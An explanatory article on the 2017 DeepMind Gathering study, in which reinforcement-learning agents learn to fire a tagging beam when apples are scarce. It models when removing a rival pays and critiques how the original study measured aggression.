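# Resource scarcity, network size and learned aggression in the Gathering game

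## What is the Gathering game, and what did the 2017 study claim?

Gathering is a two-player computer game in which artificial agents collect apples on a small grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. Five researchers at DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory, built it to study how conflict can arise between agents that each learn by trial and error from their own score alone. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) reported that agents fired more when apples were scarce, and that agents with larger neural networks fired more than those with smaller ones. The scoring did not reward attacks, but the agents learned to fire because it helped them, or seemed to help them, get apples.

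### Social dilemmas

Gathering is a social dilemma, a situation in which each individual's interest conflicts with the group's. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) describe in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the research. In their version, police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years.

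Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by one year whatever the partner does. If the partner stays silent, the suspect serves no time instead of one year, and if the partner testifies, the suspect serves two years instead of three. So both testify, and each serves a year longer than if both had stayed silent.

Game theorists strip the story down to two choices, cooperate (stay silent) and defect (testify), and four payoffs. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. Leibo and colleagues use points, where more is better, and give the Prisoner's Dilemma these values for the player choosing the row:

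| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A game of this kind counts as a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (3 against 1).
2. R > S. A player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector (3 against 0).
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 against 4 over two rounds).
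4. T > R, or P > S, or both. At least one motive to defect exists.

The two halves of the fourth condition are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector. Both are differences between payoffs and imply nothing about feelings, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, greed and fear both equal 1, so defecting is better whatever the other player does. Two other classic games each have only one of these motives. In Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0), greed is positive and fear is negative, so a player gains by exploiting a cooperator but loses by defecting against a defector. In Stag Hunt (R = 4, S = 0, T = 3, P = 1), greed is negative and fear is positive, so the only reason to defect is the worry that the other player will.

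Leibo and colleagues thought payoff tables were too simple because they treat cooperation as a single act that takes no skill. In real life, people cooperate or defect by degrees, over long stretches of time, with partial knowledge of what others are doing, and they have to learn how to do either one. They therefore applied the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to *policies*, the rules that turn what an agent sees into what it does next. R, P, S and T become the long-run returns when a cooperative policy and a defecting policy play in every pairing. If the four conditions hold for those returns from at least some starting state, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. By this test, most of the Gathering set-ups that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

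The researchers had to choose which policies in Gathering to count as defection. They used the *beam-use rate*, the number of times an agent fires divided by the time during which both players are in play. They treated policies with a high rate as defecting and those with a low rate as cooperative, and left policies in between unlabelled. This is a sensible choice, but it ignores whether shots hit, so an agent that fires often and always misses scores as aggressive, while one that fires rarely but accurately may look peaceful.

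### The rules of Gathering

Two players move around a two-dimensional grid with apples at fixed places. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and on every step both players act at the same time. A player has eight actions: step forward, step backward, step left, step right, rotate left, rotate right, fire the beam, or stand still.

Each player sees only part of the map, as a coloured image 16 squares deep and 21 wide. The image extends 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and shows nothing behind the player. A player always appears blue in its own view, and its opponent appears red.

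Collecting an apple earns one point. The apple then disappears and returns to the same spot after a fixed number of steps, N_apple, so a larger N_apple makes apples scarcer. A single spot can yield roughly 100 apples in an episode when N_apple is 10, but only about 10 when it is 100.

The beam travels straight ahead of the player who fires it. Two hits "tag" a player, and the game then removes that player for a time-out of N_tagged steps. The authors call N_tagged the "conflict-cost", since a longer time-out makes losing a fight worse. It also makes winning one more valuable, because the winner has the apples to itself for longer.

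Neither firing nor being hit directly changes a player's score. The shooter loses only the time it spends aiming and firing instead of walking towards an apple, and the tagged player loses only the apples it could have collected while it was out of the game. An attack can therefore benefit the shooter only afterwards, by letting it collect apples that its rival would have taken.

### How the agents learn

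The agents start with no knowledge of apples, beams or rivals. They improve by *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards actions that have brought more reward over time.

Each agent in the study has its own *deep Q-network* (DQN), a neural network that takes an image of the agent's current view and predicts the long-run reward for each of eight available actions. The agent normally takes the action with the highest predicted value. Between input and output, the default network has two hidden layers, each with 32 simple calculating elements called units. The 2017 study varied the number of hidden units to compare small networks with large ones. The agent chooses using only the current view, with no memory of earlier steps, so it cannot distinguish a rival in time-out from one that has walked out of the window.

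Learning consists of correcting the predictions. After each step the agent stores what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. The correction rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the view, a the action taken, r the reward received and s′ the next view. max Q(s′, a′) is the predicted value of the best next action. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ is the discount, explained below. Suppose the network predicts 2.0 for stepping forward, the step collects an apple worth 1, and the best prediction from the new position is 1.5. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.49, so the update raises the prediction from 2.0 toward that target.

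The same rule explains how an agent can learn to fire even though firing earns no reward. After the second hit, the agent's next view has no rival in it. If views like that have tended to lead to more apples, the agent already predicts a higher value for them. The correction passes some of that value back to the shot and, after further corrections, to the aiming that preceded it.

The network trains on random samples from a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience in which new entries replace old ones. The default buffer held 100,000 steps, about a hundred episodes.

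The researchers added random *exploration* so that agents would try actions other than the one that looked best. With probability epsilon, an agent ignored its network and picked one of the eight actions at random. Epsilon began at 1.0, so every action was random, and fell steadily to 0.1. At the start, each agent therefore fired on about one step in eight, which gave it plenty of experience with the beam. Even at the end of the schedule, an agent whose network never rated firing as the best action would still have fired on about 1.25 per cent of steps during training.

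The *discount* sets how much a later reward counts now. At the default of 0.99 per step, an apple 25 steps away is worth about 0.78 of an apple now, and one 100 steps away about 0.37. This matters a good deal in Gathering because tagging takes time immediately and its benefit comes later. At a discount of 0.9, the apple 25 steps away would be worth only 0.07, and the agent would discount away most of the gain from a long time-out.

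Finally, both agents are *independent learners*, meaning each learns from its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. When one changes its behaviour, the other registers only a change in the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, because the agents do not reason about each other's learning. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, which shares several DeepMind authors with the Gathering study, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out two problems with independent learning. Many learning algorithms lose their guarantee of settling on a stable answer, and an agent's policy can fit its training partner so closely that it does badly against anyone else.

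### What the study claimed

Agents learned to fire more often when apples returned slowly or time-outs were long. Agents with larger networks, meaning more hidden units, also fired more often, and according to the plain-language account this held however the researchers varied scarcity.

The authors suggest that network size "may be interpreted as" the agents' cognitive capacity. They do not claim that more capacity produces more aggression in general, and the results of their second game, Wolfpack, would contradict that claim. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal and earn more by catching it together, and larger networks cooperated more. The authors' explanation is that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which in Gathering is hitting a moving rival.

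The study's claims are descriptive. Much earlier work on learning in games was prescriptive and looked for the method an agent *should* use to play well, whereas Leibo and colleagues asked "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" On that reading, the flaws of independent learning are part of what the researchers wanted to observe, and they call the resulting instability "a feature, not a bug". An agent's firing therefore shows what this learning rule produced with this network and exploration schedule, but it does not prove that firing was the best thing to do.

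The paper and the plain-language account of the study differ somewhat in how they describe the agents' behavior. The paper compares DQN to theories of how animals form habits and limits its model to the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" and without deliberation. The plain-language account says the agents learn to "behave rationally" and presents them as an approximation of *homo economicus*, the purely self-interested actor of economic theory. The paper's description is safer. A learner that takes a random action one time in ten, has no memory and does not account for its opponent also learning may arrive at rational play, but the method does not ensure it.

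### Two games under one name

Later research also uses the name Gathering for a different game. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), a DeepMind group that included Leibo, published *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Their "commons game" also has apples, a grid and a time-out beam, and it uses the same default network, exploration schedule and discount, but its apples behave quite differently.

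| | Gathering | Commons game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 2 | 12 in the main experiments |
| Return of an eaten apple | Always after N_apple steps | By chance, with better odds when more apples stand within two squares |
| Chance of return per step | Does not apply | 0 with no apples nearby, 0.01 with one or two, 0.05 with three or four, 0.1 with more |
| A patch picked bare | Refills on the timer | Stays bare until the episode ends |
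| Hits needed to remove a player | 2 | 1 |
| Time-out | N_tagged steps, which the researchers varied | 25 steps |

In Gathering, players cannot damage the apple supply. Eating an apple early only starts its regrowth timer early, so greedy picking does no harm beyond taking apples a rival might have eaten. In the commons game, regrowth depends on nearby apples. A spot with five apples around it takes about 10 steps on average to grow a new one, a spot with one neighbouring apple takes about 100, and a spot with none never regrows. Agents that pick as fast as they can will therefore destroy the supply for everyone, themselves included. Cooperating in Gathering means not shooting, whereas in the commons game it means picking less, and shooting can protect the supply by reducing the number of pickers. A result about aggression in one game therefore can't be assumed to hold in the other.

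Some papers use the name Gathering for the commons game, in which apples regrow faster near other apples. The test games in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents* (Smith, Anthony and colleagues, 2021) and *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) are examples, and both papers cite Perolat and colleagues for the rules. Other papers call the commons game Harvest, as in *Gossip Agents* (2026), or Commons Harvest, as in *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of test games for this kind of research.

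Papers that keep the fixed timer may still change other parts of the game. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) follows the 2017 rules, with 25 steps for both the apple timer and the time-out, but puts ten agents on a map with about 120 apple spots. Lanctot and colleagues use a game they call "gathering" that has no tagging, so there is no aggression in it to measure. Readers can tell most quickly which game a paper means by checking whether an apple's return depends on its neighbours and whether players can remove one another.

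## When does removing a rival pay?

A tag in Gathering earns no points, so it benefits the shooter only if the shooter gains more apples while its rival is away than it misses while aiming. A small, simplified model illustrates this comparison. Leibo and colleagues did not propose the model, and its numbers are round assumptions, not measurements from their map.

### A model of apple flow

Suppose the map has 10 apple cells, and each grows a new apple N_apple steps after a player eats the old one. The map can then supply at most F = 10 / N_apple apples per step, called the apple flow. At N_apple = 20, F is 0.5, or one apple every two steps.

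A player also has a limit of its own, because it has to walk between apples. Let c be the most apples one player can gather per step when apples are plentiful, and set c at 0.5. A player alone on the map takes c or F, whichever is smaller. Two equally good players split the flow, so each takes c or F/2, whichever is smaller. A tag gives the shooter the difference between those two amounts for as long as the rival is away:

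gain = N_tagged × [min(c, F) − min(c, F/2)]

Against this stands the time the attack takes. Perolat and colleagues describe the same cost in their commons game, where a shooter forgoes apples while it chases and aims. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), which uses another apple game with a beam, also treats lost opportunities as the only penalty for tagging. If an attack takes k steps, the shooter gives up its ordinary share for that long:

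cost = k × min(c, F/2)

The table gives the result of one successful tag, in apples, when N_tagged is 25 and k is 6 (for example, four steps to get into line and two to fire the two hits).

| N_apple | Flow F | Per step, sharing | Per step, alone | Gain | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 4.2 | 2.0 | +2.2 |
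| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 1.5 | +4.75 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 0.75 | +2.4 |

At N_apple = 15, for example, each player collects a third of an apple per step while both are in play. With the rival gone, the shooter collects half an apple per step, which adds up to about 4.2 extra apples over 25 steps. The shooter gives up 2 apples during the six steps it spends attacking.

Results from the Gallego map give a rough check on c. The map has about 120 apple cells on a 25-step timer, so it can supply at most 4.8 apples per step. With ten players, the best programs collected 4.59 per step, or about 0.46 each, so a skilled player can gather at close to the assumed rate of 0.5. A simple program that walks to the nearest apple collected only 1.29 per step, or 0.13 each. Crowding may explain part of that, since ten copies of one program often head for the same apple, but c clearly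 depends on the player's skill as well as on the map. If c were 0.25 instead of 0.5, firing would become worthwhile at an N_apple of about 25 instead of 12, because two slow pickers get in each other's way less.

### The threshold and the peak

When N_apple is below 10, apples come back faster than both players together can pick them. Removing the rival then doesn't help the shooter collect more apples, and attacking loses it the most, because it could have earned half an apple in each step spent aiming. Between 10 and 20, two players exhaust the supply but one cannot, so removing the rival lets the shooter collect somewhat more. Above 20, one player can pick everything that grows, and being alone doubles the number of apples it collects.

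Firing breaks even where the gain equals the cost. For these rules that happens at

N_apple = (cells / 2c) × (1 + k / N_tagged) = 10 × (1 + 6/25) = 12.4

Below that value a self-interested player should leave its rival alone, and above it a successful tag pays.

Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that agents were peaceful when apples were very abundant because apples returned too fast for a single agent to collect them all, which left it no motive to attack. In the model, this motive disappears completely only when apples return faster than both players together can eat them. At N_apple = 15, the flow is 0.67, more than the 0.5 a lone player can gather, but a tag still nets 2.2 apples.

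Past N_apple = 20, a shooter gains 25 steps of its ordinary share of apples from a tag and loses 6, however scarce apples become, so the ratio of gain to loss stays at N_tagged / k, about 4.2. The net gain peaks at 4.75 apples when N_apple is 20, then shrinks because a rival takes few apples from a nearly bare map. At N_apple = 100, a tag nets just under one apple. Biologists expect a similar peak at intermediate scarcity in animals that defend food, as *Resource defense and monopolization in a marked population of ruby-throated hummingbirds* explains.

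A perfect player would tag a rival whenever doing so gained it apples, however few. If k were fixed, its beam-use rate would therefore jump from zero to its maximum at the threshold. But k varies between encounters. A rival two squares ahead might take 3 steps to tag, which is worthwhile from N_apple = 11.2, while one behind a wall might take 20, which is worthwhile only from N_apple = 18. As apples become scarcer, tagging becomes worthwhile in more encounters, so a perfect player's beam use would rise gradually and then level off. It would fall again at extreme scarcity only if the size of the advantage also mattered. That could happen in a learning agent, because a difference of one apple is harder to detect from noisy experience than a difference of five. Leibo and colleagues measured an increase in beam use as apples became scarcer, which fits the rising part of this curve.

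### Longer time-outs and impatient players

A longer time-out lowers the threshold, because the shooter benefits for longer from a single attack. With a time-out of 10 steps, firing is worthwhile from N_apple = 16; with 25 steps, from 12.4; and with 100 steps, from 10.6. The threshold never falls below 10, because removing a rival is not worthwhile when there are apples to spare, however long the time-out. If the time-out is no longer than the attack, firing is not worthwhile at any level of scarcity. The peak stays at N_apple = 20 throughout.

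So far a step of gathering has counted the same whenever it comes. With discounting, later steps count for less, so the player's 25 steps alone are worth 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ²⁴ at the moment of the tag, where γ is the discount factor. That is about 22 steps at the study's default of 0.99 and about 9 at 0.9. The table also gives their value at the start of the attack, six steps earlier, when the player has to choose.

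| Discount per step | 25 steps alone, from the tag | The same, from the start of the attack | Six steps of attack | Firing pays from N_apple = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 6 | 12.4 |
| 0.99 | 22.2 | 20.9 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 19.5 |

A discount factor of 0.99 hardly changes the decision. At 0.9, the player gains the equivalent of 4.9 steps of its share and gives up 4.7 to attack, so tagging is barely worthwhile even when apples are scarce. A longer time-out doesn't help such a player much either, because at 0.9 all future steps together are worth only 10 steps now, compared with 100 at 0.99. These totals come from the formula 1/(1 − γ), which *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) uses to measure how far ahead a forager effectively looks. The paper also proves, for its own two-player model, that an environment changing at a constant rate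 has the same effect as a steeper discount. A player that expects its surroundings to change soon would have less reason to tag a rival.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents attacked more readily when they had a higher discount parameter, which gives later rewards more weight. They said the likely reason was that the benefit of attacking comes later.

### Greed, fear and a rival that fires back

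The model so far has assumed a rival that never shoots. In the 2017 paper, greed in Gathering is the temptation to remove the rival and take all the apples, and fear is the danger of being removed by the rival. According to the paper, two aggressive players tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a player that never shoots back gets none.

The model can put numbers on that account. Suppose a peaceful player only gathers, while an aggressive one attacks whenever its rival is in play. At N_apple = 20, the average apples per step are as follows:

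- **Both peaceful (R):** each takes its half of the flow, 0.25.
- **Aggressive against peaceful (T):** the attacker spends 6 steps of every 31 on the attack and gathers alone for the other 25, for an average of 0.40.
- **Peaceful against aggressive (S):** the victim is in play for only 6 steps of every 31, and averages 0.05.
- **Both aggressive (P):** neither gathers during the fights, and each wins half of them, for an average of 0.20.

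This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like most of the dilemmas the 2017 study found in Gathering. Greed and fear are equal, at 0.15 apples per step each.

When apples are plentiful, only one of the two motives for attacking remains. At N_apple = 8, R = 0.50, T = 0.40, P = 0.20 and S = 0.10. Attacking a peaceful rival now earns less than leaving it alone, so greed is no longer a reason to attack. But a player whose rival attacks anyway still does better to fight back, because a player collects no apples while off the map, however many there are. The game is now a Stag Hunt, in which mutual peace and mutual fighting are both stable. The paper's claim that abundance removes the motive to attack therefore holds for starting a fight, but holds less well for a player already facing an aggressive rival.

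Suppose a player attacks a rival who would otherwise have left it alone, and the rival fights back and wins a fraction q of such fights. With N_apple at 20 or more, the attack is worthwhile only if q is below 0.38. At N_apple = 15 the limit is 0.17, because the winner gains less. A longer time-out raises the 0.38 limit towards one half but never past it, since it increases the loser's penalty along with the winner's gain, so attacking an evenly matched rival is never better than leaving it alone.

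*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) offers a partial check on the signs of these payoffs. It uses two-player Gathering with an apple timer of 40 steps and a time-out of 20, which on a ten-cell map would make each successful tag worth about 1.75 apples net, with k still at 6. The paper trains one policy on the agent's own reward alone and another that also gives half weight to the other player's reward, then mixes the two in different proportions. Against a given opponent, the less cooperative mixtures earned more for the agent using them. This is consistent with positive greed, although the mixtures could differ in how they gather as well as in how often they fire.

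*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) reports per-step payoffs for two agents in the commons game: R of about 0.3, T of about 0.9, P of about 0.06 and S of about −0.01, which includes a small penalty for each step. These payoffs also form a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their relative sizes are very different from those in the apple-flow model. In the commons game, attacking a peaceful player earns three times what each player earns when both are peaceful. In the model, an attacker can at most double its share, by taking the rival's half of a fixed supply. Mutual aggression cuts each player's income by four-fifths in the commons game and by only a fifth in the model. Attackers in the commons game also strip the patches and stop the apples regrowing, so players lose future apples as well as time. The apple-flow model therefore doesn't carry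 over to that game.

### What the model leaves out

Setting k to 6 assumes that both shots hit. If only half of shots hit, the two hits take four shots on average, k rises to 8, and firing is worthwhile only when N_apple is at least 13.2. If one shot in ten hits, k is 24 and the attack takes almost as long as the time-out it causes. With a discount of 0.99, a player with that accuracy should never fire.

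**Travel.** F is a ceiling that players reach only if they eat each apple the moment it appears, because a cell's timer does not start until its apple has gone. An apple that sits uneaten for five steps delays the next one by five steps. A lone player may not be able to keep up with cells spread across the map, so it may gather less than the model allows, which would make a tag less valuable. The best Gathering program in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a paper in which a language model writes programs to play these games, accounts for both travel and regrowth. It scores each apple by its walking distance or its remaining regrowth time, whichever is larger, and heads for the apple with the lowest score.

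Chasing a rival also takes time, which adds to k. For example, one program in Gallego's study fires at once if it has a finishing shot, or turns to line one up. It chases a rival within eight squares that has already been hit, but opens fire on an unhit rival only within two squares. It also flees when one more hit would remove it, and every attack takes longer against a rival that does the same.

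When a third player is on the map, it shares the benefit of a tag without giving up any apples to make it. When apples are scarce, the ratio of apples gained to apples given up falls from N_tagged / k with two players to N_tagged / (k × (m − 1)) with m players. For the numbers used above, the tagger gains more apples than it gives up when there are up to five players, but not when there are six. When there are ten, it gains less than half of what it gives up.

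The model gives the value of an attack only for a player that already knows how to carry one out. An untrained agent fires mostly at nothing, so firing mostly wastes its time. Both it and its rival are also slow at gathering, which makes apples effectively more plentiful than their respawn time implies and further reduces the value of a tag. Both effects discourage firing early in training, even on maps where a skilled shooter would profit. An agent can discover that profit only if it lands two hits by chance often enough to learn from them.

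## Do agents fire more when apples are scarce?

Agents in the 2017 experiment fired more when apples were scarce and when time-outs were long, which fits the apple-flow model. But the researchers counted shots rather than successful attacks, and agents have time to spare when apples are scarce, so it is harder to tell why they fired.

### The experiment

Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, under different combinations of the apple timer, N_apple, and the time-out, N_tagged. They then measured the beam-use rate, the number of shots divided by the time both players were in play.

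Agents trained with scarce apples or long time-outs were highly aggressive by this measure, and those trained with plentiful apples or short time-outs were less aggressive. When apples were very abundant, agents did not learn to attack even if they gave heavy weight to future rewards. In a plot in Leibo and colleagues' plain-language account, aggressiveness rises with scarcity for both a small and a large network.

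The paper presents these results as plots and doesn't give the timer values or firing rates in its text, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. It is also unclear from the text whether firing began to rise near an N_apple of 12, the threshold the apple-flow model predicts for a 25-step time-out.

The paper's main text describes policies as highly aggressive where apples were scarce *or* time-outs were long, but a figure caption refers to environments that *combine* scarcity with costly conflict. The difference matters because in the apple-flow model, firing is worthwhile only when apples are scarce and time-outs are long. A plot that matched the model would show frequent firing only in the corner where both timers are long.

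Differences between settings appeared "quite early in training" and mostly lasted. When further training changed an agent's firing rate, the rate almost always rose. Early differences could easily reinforce themselves, because once one agent has learned to fire, the other trains against an aggressive rival. In the model, a player with an aggressive rival does better to fight back even when apples are plentiful.

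The plain-language account describes scarcity as a reduction in "the number of apples", but the experiment changed how quickly apples grew back. Ten apple cells on a 40-step timer and five cells on a 20-step timer both supply 0.25 apples per step, but with five cells the players have fewer places to go, so they meet more often and need less time to line up a shot. The experiment supports a claim about slow regrowth, and a map with fewer apple cells might produce a steeper or otherwise different curve.

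### Why longer time-outs bring more firing

A longer time-out encouraged fighting because the shooter gets the apples that the victim misses. The paper's name for the time-out, "conflict-cost", might suggest the opposite effect.

In the apple-flow model at N_apple = 20, a victim loses 2.5 apples during a 10-step time-out and the shooter collects 2.5 more. With a 100-step time-out, both amounts rise to 25. The shooter loses about 1.5 apples by attacking in either case, so its net gain from a tag rises from about 1 apple to about 23.5.

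The name "conflict-cost" is accurate when apples are plentiful. At N_apple = 8, a victim loses 12.5 apples during a 25-step time-out, and the shooter gains nothing.

In the model, attacking an evenly matched rival never gives an agent a net gain, however long the time-out. But fights in Gathering can be uneven, because an agent can sometimes shoot a rival that is facing away. A longer time-out makes such an ambush more valuable.

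The researchers could have made conflict more harmful without increasing the gain from winning by deducting points from a tagged player and keeping the time-out short. Cleanup, a related game in which players must clear waste from a river before apples will grow, has a penalty of this type. Gallego describes a penalty beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and also removes the target for 25 steps. If Gathering agents also fired more under a points penalty, the reason would have to be fear of a hostile rival, because the penalty would not bring the shooter any extra apples.

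### What the beam-use rate counts

The rate counts shots whether or not they hit, so it can rank a harmless agent as more aggressive than a harmful one. Suppose one agent fires 100 times in a 1,000-step episode and misses every time. Its rate is 0.1. Another agent fires 20 times, hits with every shot and removes its rival ten times for 25 steps each. Both players are then in play together for only 750 steps, so the second agent's rate is 20/750, or about 0.027. The first agent's rate is almost four times as high, even though the second kept its rival off the map for a quarter of the episode. An agent's rate can even fall as its aim improves, because it needs fewer shots for each tag.

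The denominator raises a second difficulty. It leaves out the time when a rival is absent, because a player has no one to attack then, so the count of shots should leave out the same period. The researchers counted beam actions "during a time horizon" but do not specify whether they excluded shots fired while the rival was in time-out. Agents cannot tell a removed rival from one that is out of view, so they may well fire during those periods.

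If the researchers did count those shots, a longer time-out would raise the rate without any change in behaviour. Suppose an agent fires 50 shots and tags its rival ten times per episode, regardless of the time-out length. With 25-step time-outs, both players are in play for 750 steps and the rate is 0.067. With 50-step time-outs, they are both in play for 500 steps and the rate is 0.10, which is 50% higher. This error could explain part of the time-out result, and part of the scarcity result too if agents tag each other more often when apples are scarce. Counting only the shots fired while both players are in play would remove the error.

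The paper also doesn't say whether random exploration, which it describes as part of training, was still on when the researchers measured the firing rate. If exploration stayed at its final level of 0.1, random actions alone would give a rate of 0.0125, and an agent that always chose to fire would have a rate of about 0.91.

The researchers report that learning almost always raised the firing rate, which weakly suggests that they switched exploration off for measurement or started counting after it had declined. If they had counted exploratory shots from the start, every agent would have begun at about one shot in eight steps, and the peaceful ones would then have fired less and less. Random shots at a fixed level could not create the scarcity trend anyway, because agents would fire them at the same rate whether apples were scarce or plentiful. But because of these random shots, a rate of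 0.01 should count as no deliberate firing.

### Firing with nothing better to do

An agent that fires gives up only one step. That step is valuable when an apple is within reach, but when the nearest apple will not return for 20 steps, the agent loses nothing by firing.

Agents have more of these spare steps when apples are scarcer. In the apple-flow model, a player needs half its time to collect its share of the apples at N_apple = 20 and a tenth at N_apple = 100. The table shows the spare time and the beam-use rate that would result if an agent chose at random among its eight actions on every spare step and never fired otherwise.

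| N_apple | Time spent gathering | Spare time | Beam-use rate from random choices in spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 15 | 67% | 33% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 0.06 |
| 40 | 25% | 75% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

Agents have spare time once N_apple passes 10, which is also where being alone on the map starts to be an advantage. An agent that fired only to pass the time would therefore also be peaceful when apples were abundant and fire more as they became scarce. A scarcity curve alone cannot show whether spare time or the advantage of being alone caused the firing.

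The learning rule makes idle firing plausible. Standing still and firing at nothing leave the agent in the same place with the same view, so training pushes the predicted values of the two actions towards each other. The agent then picks the action with the slightly higher value every time it sees that view. If the network's value for firing is slightly higher, the agent will fire on every such step, which could push the rate far above the figures in the table, but if the value for standing still is higher, it might never fire when idle. Idle firing would therefore vary a good deal from one training run to the next.

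Spare time can also help an agent that is really trying to remove its rival. In the model, an attacker misses apples while it aims, but an agent that attacks while waiting for apples to return misses very few. Scarcity then makes a successful tag more valuable and reduces the number of apples an agent loses by attempting one.

The time-out result is the paper's best evidence against the explanation that agents fired only to fill time. A longer time-out doesn't change how fast apples grow, so it would give such agents little reason to fire more, but it would give a clear reason to agents that fired to be alone with the apples. The effect of the discount supports the same conclusion, since agents that valued later rewards more also fired more. I wouldn't rely on the time-out result alone, because it is unclear which shots the researchers counted.

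### Separating idle shots from attacks

The most direct control is a harmless beam, which agents could still fire and see on screen but which would do nothing when it hit. Any remaining firing could not be an attempt to remove the rival, and the difference between the two scarcity curves would show how much of the original firing depended on removal. The 2017 experiment came close to this with its shortest time-outs, since removing a rival for only a few steps gains an agent almost nothing. Agents there were less aggressive, which is encouraging. However, the text gives no firing rate for short time-outs combined with very scarce apples, the case that matters here.

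Perolat and colleagues trained agents in a version of the commons game without the beam. Comparing the versions with and without it shows how tagging affects the apple supply, but cannot separate idle shots from attacks, because agents cannot fire without a beam.

A small penalty per shot would also help. At 0.05 apples a shot, firing at nothing becomes slightly worse than standing still, so an idle agent should stop firing. The penalty would have little effect on attackers. An attacker that hits with half its shots needs about four shots for a tag, so its net gain at N_apple = 20 would fall only from 4.25 apples to 4.05. At 1 point a shot, as in Cleanup, the net gain would fall to 0.25, and the penalty would suppress strategic firing along with idle firing. Even a small penalty could distort learning, because beginners miss most of their shots and might stop using the beam before they learned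 to aim. Researchers could avoid this by introducing the penalty only after the agents had learned to hit.

*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a penalty of this sort in its game *Jungle*, where 20 agents share 12 stationary foods and lose a little reward for attacking an empty square. The researchers also counted attacks between agents instead of all attempts. Agents trained with ordinary DQN averaged 7.35 attacks and a reward of 0.24, while agents trained with the paper's own method averaged 1.14 and 0.66. The penalty for misses clearly did not stop the DQN agents from attacking. But an attack in *Jungle* earns more reward than food does, so the agents had a reason to attack that was unrelated to scarcity.

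Counting hits or tags would fix the problem of wild shots. Gallego's ten-player study uses Perolat and colleagues' "peace" score, the average number of players in play at each step. In a two-player game the maximum is 2, and a single 25-step removal in a 1,000-step episode lowers the score by 0.025. The score ignores shots that miss, but some of those may matter. In a screenshot in the 2017 paper, one player fires at the spot where apples regrow while the other approaches. If a rival learns to stay away from a square under fire, the shooter gets the apples without hitting anyone. The beam-use rate and the number of tags together are more informative than either alone.

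The easiest way to test whether agents fire out of idleness requires no new training. Agents with nothing to do should also stand still and rotate more, since those actions are as useless as firing at nothing. If firing rose with scarcity but standing still and rotating did not, idleness would be a poor explanation. Researchers could also record, for each shot, whether the rival was in the beam's path and whether an apple was nearby. An attacker would fire mostly when the rival was in the beam's path, and an idle agent mostly when no apple was nearby.

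### Seeds and spread

Training a network involves a lot of chance, from its starting weights to its random exploratory moves, so researchers normally repeat each run with different random seeds and report how much the results vary. The 2017 paper does not state how many runs it used to calculate each beam-use rate, and its text gives no measure of how much the rates varied. Some plots show averages, but the text does not specify what the researchers averaged over.

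The omission matters more in this game than in many others because, in the model, mutual peace and mutual fighting are both stable when apples are plentiful. Two runs with identical settings could therefore end up in different states because of a few lucky hits early on. An average firing rate of 0.1 could mean that every pair fired on a tenth of steps, which would suggest that agents respond gradually to scarcity. It could also mean that one pair in five fired on half of the steps and the rest never fired, which would suggest that scarcity makes a sudden switch to fighting more likely.

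The rise in firing appeared over many combinations of settings, so it is unlikely to come from one odd run. Its direction was also the same when the discount, the replay buffer and the network size varied. I trust the overall rise more than the exact value of any point on the curve.

### Later versions of the game

Several researchers have rebuilt Gathering or a close relative, but none of the versions below varies the apple timer and reports how firing changes.

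The closest study is *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, which keeps two players, two hits per tag and no penalty for firing. Its agents learn with an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another estimates how good the situation is. The paper cites the 2017 scarcity result and discusses changing the environment to obtain more and less cooperative policies. It changes the agents' rewards instead, partly because researchers cannot always alter a game's engine, so the apple timer and the time-out stay fixed throughout.

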